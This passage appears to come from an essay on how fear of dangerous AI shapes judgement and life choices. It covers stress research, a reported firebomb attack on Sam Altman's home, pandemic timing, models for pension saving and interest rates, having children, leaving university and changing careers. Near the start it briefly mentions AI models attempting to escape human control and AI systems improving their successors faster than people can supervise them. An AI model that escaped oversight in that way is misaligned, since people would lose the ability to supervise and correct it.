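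Some policies also serve both concerns. If inspectors can test a company's models before release, they can look for racial bias and for attempts to escape human control. Funding is more likely to be a trade-off, since a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two groups.

### What urgency does to judgement

In an experiment by the psychologist Giora Keinan, published in 1987, students answered multiple-choice word puzzles on a computer. Those who expected electric shocks, which never came, more often picked an answer before looking at all the options, and they searched less systematically. Salamon's interns, who exhausted themselves on more or less random machine learning projects, may have done something similar.

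Stress has a small average effect on decisions. *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) pooled 32 datasets from 1,829 people and found that stress made people take more risks and decide worse, by 0.17 standard deviations. Stress worsened decisions in tasks where taking risks was a mistake (by 0.26) but not in the others (0.01).

Laboratory stress usually lasts minutes, so these experiments are better evidence about the hour after someone reads a terrifying post than about years of worry. Avoiding large decisions in that hour is a sensible precaution. Marta could wait a week before resigning from her school and lose almost nothing, even if AI became dangerous within two years.

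Fear also affects how likely people think a danger is. Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans in a study by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues put their own chance of being hurt by terrorism in the next year at about 20%, far higher than the share of Americans who were. Participants who had been asked to dwell on what frightened them about the attacks gave higher estimates of risk than those asked to dwell on what angered them. Someone who has just spent an hour imagining extinction should therefore be wary of the probability they then assign to it.

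That fear also led to deaths. Many Americans responded to a real danger by driving instead of flying, although driving the same distance is far more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 more people died on the roads in the year after the attacks as a result.

### Rash and violent acts

People who are certain that the world will soon end sometimes do things they can't undo. In 2011 a retired transport worker in New York spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgement Day would come on 21 May. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader predicted an imminent world war, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed 13 people. Prophecy was one motive, and another was to disrupt an expected police raid.

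Early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt. According to Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO*, prosecutors say he believed AI could lead to "the extinction of humanity" and was carrying a plan to kill Altman and a list of other senior figures in AI. He faces charges including attempted murder and arson. On 8 July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set a date for a preliminary hearing and that new details had emerged about the man's mental health. If he did it, his beliefs may be only part of the reason.

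IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026) points out that such violence is rare. By Pew's figures, well over 100 million American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, so one alleged attacker is almost no evidence of how concern will affect any particular person. The case matters more to someone who addresses the whole public. If, hypothetically, one person in 50 million responded to a warning with violence, a post that reached 100 million people would lead to two attacks. That risk justifies condemning violence in the same post, but it is a poor reason to keep quiet about a danger to everyone.

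The campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack and argued that more people may act alone if they have no peaceful ways to act, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). This sounds right, and it fits the evidence that frightened people respond better when they have something useful to do. But a peaceful outlet apparently wasn't enough for the accused man, who had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier. He posted 34 messages there, including one that a moderator warned him about, and took no other part in the group.

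### The cost of too little alarm

People can also die because nobody was alarmed enough. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the British governments had done "too little, too late", and called February 2020 a lost month. It cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020. That figure depends on the model and can't be tested directly. But because the virus was spreading exponentially, even a short delay mattered, and officials who waited until the danger felt real were bound to act late.

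This is an example of Carlsmith's argument. A minister who could foresee in February that full hospitals would horrify her in April had reason to act immediately. The same could be true of AI if systems start improving their successors faster than people can supervise them, although nobody has yet shown that they will.

Early alarm can be wrong too. In 1976 a new swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, and American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. They vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine gave roughly one recipient in 100,000 a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The officials weren't necessarily foolish, since they had to decide before anyone knew whether the virus would spread, but they could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak.

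Taiwan responded early to COVID-19 without needing its officials to be frightened at the right moment. After the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related virus, it had set up a command centre and written plans for the next epidemic. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) describes officials boarding flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 to check passengers for fever and pneumonia, when China had reported only a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. Fear of SARS probably helped to get those plans written, but by 2019 following them was part of the officials' job.

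## Saving, children and careers under an uncertain horizon

Taiwan's officials had made plans long before anyone knew how dangerous the new virus was. Most people have no such plan for AI, but they still have to decide, before the experts agree, how much to pay into a pension, whether to have a baby and whether to finish a degree. Each of these decisions depends on what the next thirty years will be like.

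### Choices that work in either future

Zvi Mowshowitz is pessimistic about AI, but in 2023 he told worried readers that "Normal Life is Worth Living". His rule is to prefer choices you could live with whether or not the world changes radically. Under this rule, people should keep saving, have children if they want them, and avoid borrowing money they don't expect to repay.

Mowshowitz mainly argues that people have no good way to trade an ordinary future for a much better present. Someone who empties her savings to enjoy her last years may have a thrilling week, and perhaps a good month, but he thinks the pleasure soon feels empty. Even the shortest forecasts he has seen leave her enough years to face the debts. She would also find it harder to change her mind about AI, because she would have to admit that she had ruined herself for nothing. He does accept small shifts, such as taking a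 long-planned trip this year instead of in ten years.

He mentions that the RAND Corporation's nuclear strategists famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts, as a precedent for living as if there were no future. If the story is true, any strategist who lived to 85 had reason to regret not saving, but one reader searched for a source and couldn't find one.

In a later comment under *AI Practical Advice for the Worried* on the forum LessWrong, someone who appears to be Mowshowitz said he no longer endorsed quite everything in the essay. He still thought its core messages were true, but wanted to update it for 2025. A reader agreed that it needed updating. They had been about to share it with someone newly frightened of AI, but thought ordinary life staying much the same was now less likely than world leaders adopting a halfway sensible solution.

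The rule works fairly well despite that objection, since it requires only a reasonable chance that money, health and qualifications will still matter. It helps less with a decision like whether to have children, which some people think would be terrible to get wrong in either future.

### How much to save

A simple model shows how much the prospect of upheaval should change a person's saving. Suppose you earn all your income in the first half of your adult life and live on your savings in the second. You care equally about both halves, and savings earn no interest. Let s be the share of income you save, and let q be the chance that your savings will be useless, because you are dead or because AI has made everyone so rich that they hardly matter. Suppose also that every doubling of your spending adds the same amount to your wellbeing, which economists call logarithmic utility. You should then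 choose s to maximise:

ln(1 − s) + (1 − q) × ln(s)

At the best value of s, moving one more pound from the first half of your life to the second would make you no better off. This gives:

s = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

Hardly anyone is retired for as long as they work, so the last column of the table applies the same reasoning to someone who works for 40 years and is retired for 20.

| Chance that savings will be useless | Share to save, equal halves | Share to save, 40 years' work and 20 retired |
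| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% | 31% |
| 20% | 44% | 29% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% | 5% |

If q is 10%, someone who would otherwise put £300 a month into a pension should put in about £280. In this model, the best cut is never a larger proportion of your saving than q. Adding interest wouldn't change the shares. A higher return makes saving more rewarding but also lets you save less for the same retirement, and with logarithmic utility these effects cancel out.

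Moderate mistakes cost about the same in either direction. In the version with equal halves, a woman who saves a third of her income because she puts q at 50%, when it is really zero, loses the equivalent of about 6% of her lifetime spending. She loses about the same if she saves half when q is really 50%. With extreme mistakes, the losses differ more. Saving 9% when q is zero costs her more than 40%, while saving half when q is 90% costs her 32%. If she saves nothing and the world carries on, she has nothing to live on later.

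The model leaves out the possibility that AI makes savings more valuable by destroying wages. Take Priya, who expects to earn the same amount in both halves of her life and so doesn't need to save at all. If there is a 20% chance that AI will make her work worthless in the second half, she should maximise:

ln(1 − s) + 0.8 × ln(1 + s) + 0.2 × ln(s)

The answer is to save 27% of her income now. If we add a 20% chance that her savings will be useless, and reduce the chance of a normal future to 60%, this falls only to 24%. Generous unemployment benefits would lower both figures. But for someone who relies on wages, the chance of losing them raises the amount worth saving by much more than an equal chance of extinction lowers it.

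### What people do with their pensions

Some people who expect transformative AI have already cut back on saving. At a London party in 2022, an alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The guest who recalls this warns that their memory is only so-so. A 34-year-old reader of Mowshowitz's essay still saves, but less than a few years ago, and spends the difference now.

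Contributing the minimum to a pension is better than contributing nothing, since British employers generally have to contribute as well. But British savers can't withdraw most pension money until age 55, rising to 57 in April 2028, so a worried saver there has a reason to keep some money outside a pension. Americans can withdraw theirs sooner, though Mowshowitz points out that emptying a US retirement account early costs a 10% penalty plus income tax. He thinks the tax advantages outweigh the penalty before very long.

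Whether a tax-deferred retirement account beats an ordinary one when the money is withdrawn early depends on the saver's tax rates. Someone who pays 22% both when she saves and when she withdraws keeps 68 cents of each dollar after tax and the 10% penalty, compared with 78 cents in an ordinary account. At 5% interest, with the ordinary account taxed every year, she would need about 13 years to make up the difference. The retirement account does better if she loses her job, the future many workers fear most. If she saves while paying 24% and withdraws when her rate has fallen to 12%, she keeps 78 cents instead of 76 and is ahead from the start.

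Others say that saving will soon be pointless. In her syndicated column *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) reports Elon Musk's prediction that AI will create so much abundance that within a decade or two people won't need to save for retirement. Schrager, who calls herself an AI optimist, disagrees because people save to protect themselves against an uncertain future, and not even Musk knows which future is coming. Her argument is persuasive, because missing some restaurant meals to save money that turns out not to be needed is much less bad than being poor at 75, which could happen to someone who took Musk's advice if he is wrong.

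The opposite advice is also popular. *Newsletter for Feb 14, 2026* (2026), from the personal finance blog Financial Samurai, challenges readers to save at least half their income in case AI lowers wages and eliminates jobs. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by the economist Maresca, models another reason to save. In the model, AI takes over the income that workers now earn, and each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. Maresca's forum post *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* adds that the extra saving lowers spending at first but raises it later, even if the technology never comes.

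Nobody knows whether AI labour would go to the wealthy in that way, since governments could tax it or share it out. People who fear that governments won't do so talk of a "permanent underclass" of everyone who owns too little when AI takes over the work. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander tells them that if they are living at such an important moment, they would do better to be remembered for an act of kindness than for owning a bigger moon than everyone else. His advice suits a well-paid programmer better than a cleaner with no savings, who has good reason to want six months' rent in the bank.

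A commenter on *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* plans to buy shares in companies developing artificial general intelligence, as protection against losing work to automation. This is sound in principle, because the shares could rise in value when AI takes the commenter's job. But AI could take the job while competition eliminates those companies' profits, so another commenter's suggestion to diversify is good.

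People can also spend heavily on something urgent while still saving for retirement. Kaufman's *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* describes a household with three children that gave away 81% of its income in 2025 and still put $4,300 a month into retirement accounts. It did this partly by drawing down its other savings by $6,400 a month, which most families couldn't do for long.

### What interest rates say about the future

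If many investors expected AI to transform the world soon, interest rates might already reflect it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that this expectation should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether people expect AI to go well or badly. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in 2050, and even less if they expect to be dead by then. With less saving, borrowers would have to offer lenders higher rates.

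When Chow and colleagues first made the argument on a forum, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors can know, favors the first explanation.

We can use q again to see how much a fear of AI should raise rates. If there is a chance q that money will be useless in T years, then a bond that pays out in T years is worth only 1 − q of its usual price. Its yearly return therefore has to rise by about:

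−ln(1 − q) / T

For a 30-year bond, a 10% chance of upheaval adds about 0.35 percentage points to the interest rate, a 50% chance adds 2.3, and a 90% chance adds 7.7. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide 0.35 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a whole aren't nearly certain of upheaval, but investors could still think the chance is around 10%.

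There are also reasons to doubt that expecting AI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on what growth brings. If growth only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar in 2050 would matter little to them. But if it also brought a treatment that added thirty healthy years to a person's life, people might save hard to afford it, which would push rates down. Investors might also see some chance of rapid growth and some chance of decades of stagnation, with the effects on rates roughly cancelling out. One respondent agreed that this fitted the low rates but thought stagnation unlikely.

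A more basic problem is that investors have little to gain from predicting the end of the world. *How to plan for a radically uncertain future* quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who observes that people who invest for an apocalypse miss good opportunities if it doesn't happen and are left with worthless money if it does. In the forum debate *AGI and the EMH*, a commenter suggests that traders may ignore transformative AI because they can't profit from analysing it. If so, bond prices are weaker evidence about extinction than about growth, since an investor who correctly predicts a boom can still spend the profit.

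In the baseline version of Maresca's model, the race for wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Rates could therefore rise either because people had stopped saving or because they were competing to save, so even a sharp rise wouldn't help Priya decide whether to save more or less.

Someone who is sure the markets are wrong could borrow now at a low fixed rate. Mowshowitz advises nearly everyone against this, except for a mortgage. Suppose a man borrows £50,000 at 8% and has to repay it all in seven years. If the world is still here, he will owe about £85,700. If he saves to repay it, he can't spend much more in the meantime than he could have without the loan, and if he doesn't save, he may lose his home. Mowshowitz adds that most people can borrow only a limited amount and may need to borrow later for a better reason. A house ties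 up money and can make it harder to move, but its owner can usually sell it, so buying one is easier to undo than spending a loan on holidays.

### Whether to have children

Mowshowitz tells nearly everyone who wonders about it that having children still makes sense. He would much rather exist for a while than never exist, and he thinks children make their parents' lives better, even if the world then ends, and give them something to protect. He would consider different advice only for a handful of people who are uniquely placed to reduce the danger. He doesn't accept lack of time as a reason for anyone else, because he thinks nobody can do creative work all day.

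Ruby became a parent while expecting disaster and found that parenthood made the expectation more painful. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby grieves at being unable to promise a daughter even an adolescence. Ruby's wife wrote the baby a letter saying that they might not be able to give her a good world, or one that would last much longer, but that they could offer "a house filled with love". Parents can still provide that, and a happy afternoon at the age of four is good for a child however long she lives.

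A commenter on *AI Practical Advice for the Worried* would love to have healthy children but has decided against it, expecting that they would probably die young. Wanting to avoid that grief is understandable, but it is less clear that the decision spares a child anything. A girl who dies after ten happy years has lost a great deal, yet few people would say it was better for her never to have lived. In 1800 roughly four in ten children worldwide died before they were five, and we don't usually think their parents wronged them by having them. But those parents had far less control over whether to have children, so the comparison can't settle what a couple should do today.

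Other people fear something worse than an early death. Another commenter is reluctant to create someone who might suffer unimaginably, and points to researchers who think s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, are about as likely as extinction. But as a later reply in the thread explains, common definitions of an s-risk would include a thousand planets just like Earth, because they would contain a thousand times as much suffering. A child on one of those planets would be no worse off than a child today. Prospective parents need to know how likely it is that their own child would be kept alive in agony, which is a much narrower possibility. One person in the discussion said most people on the forum seemed to think it very unlikely. Someone who takes it seriously can reasonably decide not to have children, although the commenter who worried about s-risks admits that a child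 might also live for billions of years in a utopia.

Expecting upheaval can also be a reason to have children sooner. One reader who wanted to spend more on the present thought this might mean having children before saving for childcare, a bigger home and education. The 34-year-old who was saving less had instead become less likely to have biological children, partly because their partner was older and neither of them would be ready for three years, but was more open to adopting.

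Fear about the future affects how people talk about parenthood. In Hickman and colleagues' survey of climate anxiety, 39% of the young people said they were hesitant to have children. But hesitation at 20 poorly predicts what someone will do at 32, and fear about AI may not affect people in the same way as fear about climate change.

A couple can't undo having a child, but if they wait for the danger from AI to pass, they may wait too long to have one. The demographer Henri Leridon estimated in 2004 that 75% of women who start trying at 30 will conceive within a year and go on to have a baby, compared with 66% at 35 and 44% at 40. A woman of 28 who is unsure can therefore wait two years with little effect on her chances, but the same wait at 38 would lower them much more. The forecasts may also be no clearer after two years. If a couple would want a child in an ordinary future and would still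 be glad to have had one if the future turned out to be short, AI gives them little reason to wait.

Parents then have to decide what to tell their children. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his, but sees no use in telling a child that she may not grow up. One parent in the discussion has a daughter who learned about the dinosaurs at four and began looking out the window for asteroids, though she didn't seem very upset. An eight-year-old in the same family asked whether humans would go extinct within the child's lifetime. The father said definitely not, since humans can't be extinct while one is still alive, but this didn't comfort the child.

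### Leaving university

In *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, Mahajan (2025) describes a term in which the AI model Claude went from being unable to do his homework to solving it easily. Some of his classmates joined start-ups or hurried to finish their degrees. In one lecture, the students in front of him ignored the professor and wrote to hiring managers, hoping to escape the permanent underclass. Mahajan stopped going to lectures because he could no longer justify the time, and in a class of 300 nobody noticed. But he stayed at university and now spends most of his days in its research building.

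Some students have dropped out of university over AI. In August 2025 Forbes reported on one who had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried that AI might kill her before she could graduate, and had taken a job at a non-profit working on AI safety. A few such stories can't show how common this is, and students have long left university for start-ups.

The financial case for leaving is weak unless someone is almost certain about the future. Take a student with two years left, whose degree would raise her pay by half. If AI will end all paid work in five years, she earns more by leaving now, because she gets five years' pay instead of three years at the higher rate. If work will continue for forty years, she earns far more by finishing. Let x be the chance that work ends in five years. In units of a non-graduate's yearly pay, her expected earnings are:

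finishing: 1.5 × (3x + 38 × (1 − x))

leaving: 5x + 40 × (1 − x)

These are equal when x is about 97%, or 86% if the degree would raise her pay by only a quarter. Tuition fees would lower both percentages. Very few forecasters are that confident that paid work will end within five years.

A student who leaves university to work on the dangers of AI isn't mainly trying to maximise her earnings. If she already has a good offer and thinks the next two years matter most, waiting could be a mistake she can't undo. She should still ask for a leave of absence before dropping out, because that may let her return if the job disappoints her or the forecasts change.

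Degrees also teach people things. A 51-year-old part-time professor replied to Mahajan that students who read advanced material without working through the problems can end up understanding it only superficially. He thought it extremely likely that Mahajan would live through his 30s and 40s, though another reader wanted a number for "extremely likely". The professor advised choosing courses carefully rather than abandoning lectures altogether, which sacrifices little in either future. A 15-year-old who wondered whether to prepare for exams that might be irrelevant in five years has an easier decision, because the exams take only a few months and failing them would close off many more options than passing them.

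### Choosing work

Workers get plenty of confident advice about AI. In *Can you tinker your way out of the permanent underclass?*, Piper (2026) writes that fear for jobs has created a market for columns on how to come out ahead, and that many early users take comfort in the hope that knowing the tools will protect them. That knowledge may help for a while, but it stops being an advantage once everyone can use the tools.

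Predictions about which jobs are safe from AI have been poor too. In 2023 Mowshowitz observed that the earlier ones all seemed to have been wrong. Readers of *AI Practical Advice for the Worried* still made more. One recommended becoming a therapist, tutor or childcare worker, because people want a human for those jobs. Another expected AI to replace therapists and tutors within a few years, and preferred plumbing, carpet fitting and construction. They agreed only about childcare, which is badly paid in many countries.

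Mowshowitz therefore advises people to consider AI if they are already choosing a new career, but not to leave their present job yet. In *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argues that when AI takes over part of a job, the remaining parts can become more valuable, so people should learn skills that AI lacks and that are needed to deploy it. A translator might move towards checking contracts in which a mistake would be expensive. This could give her several good years, but no skill will protect her wages if AI eventually does the whole job better and more cheaply.

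One 24-year-old software engineer tried hard to plan for AI, then realised that every plan that came to mind was worth doing anyway. The engineer felt this made planning futile and settled for enjoying the work while it lasted. But Mowshowitz recommends plans that are worth following whether or not transformative AI arrives, and someone who has found one can stop searching.

Leaving a steady job in a panic is usually a bigger risk than staying a little too long, though how much bigger depends on the job. A chemistry teacher like Marta could probably find another post if she resigned and regretted it, since many schools struggle to recruit science teachers. But a 58-year-old translator who gave up her clients to retrain as a plumber might never get them back. She could take an evening course first and keep translating during the day.
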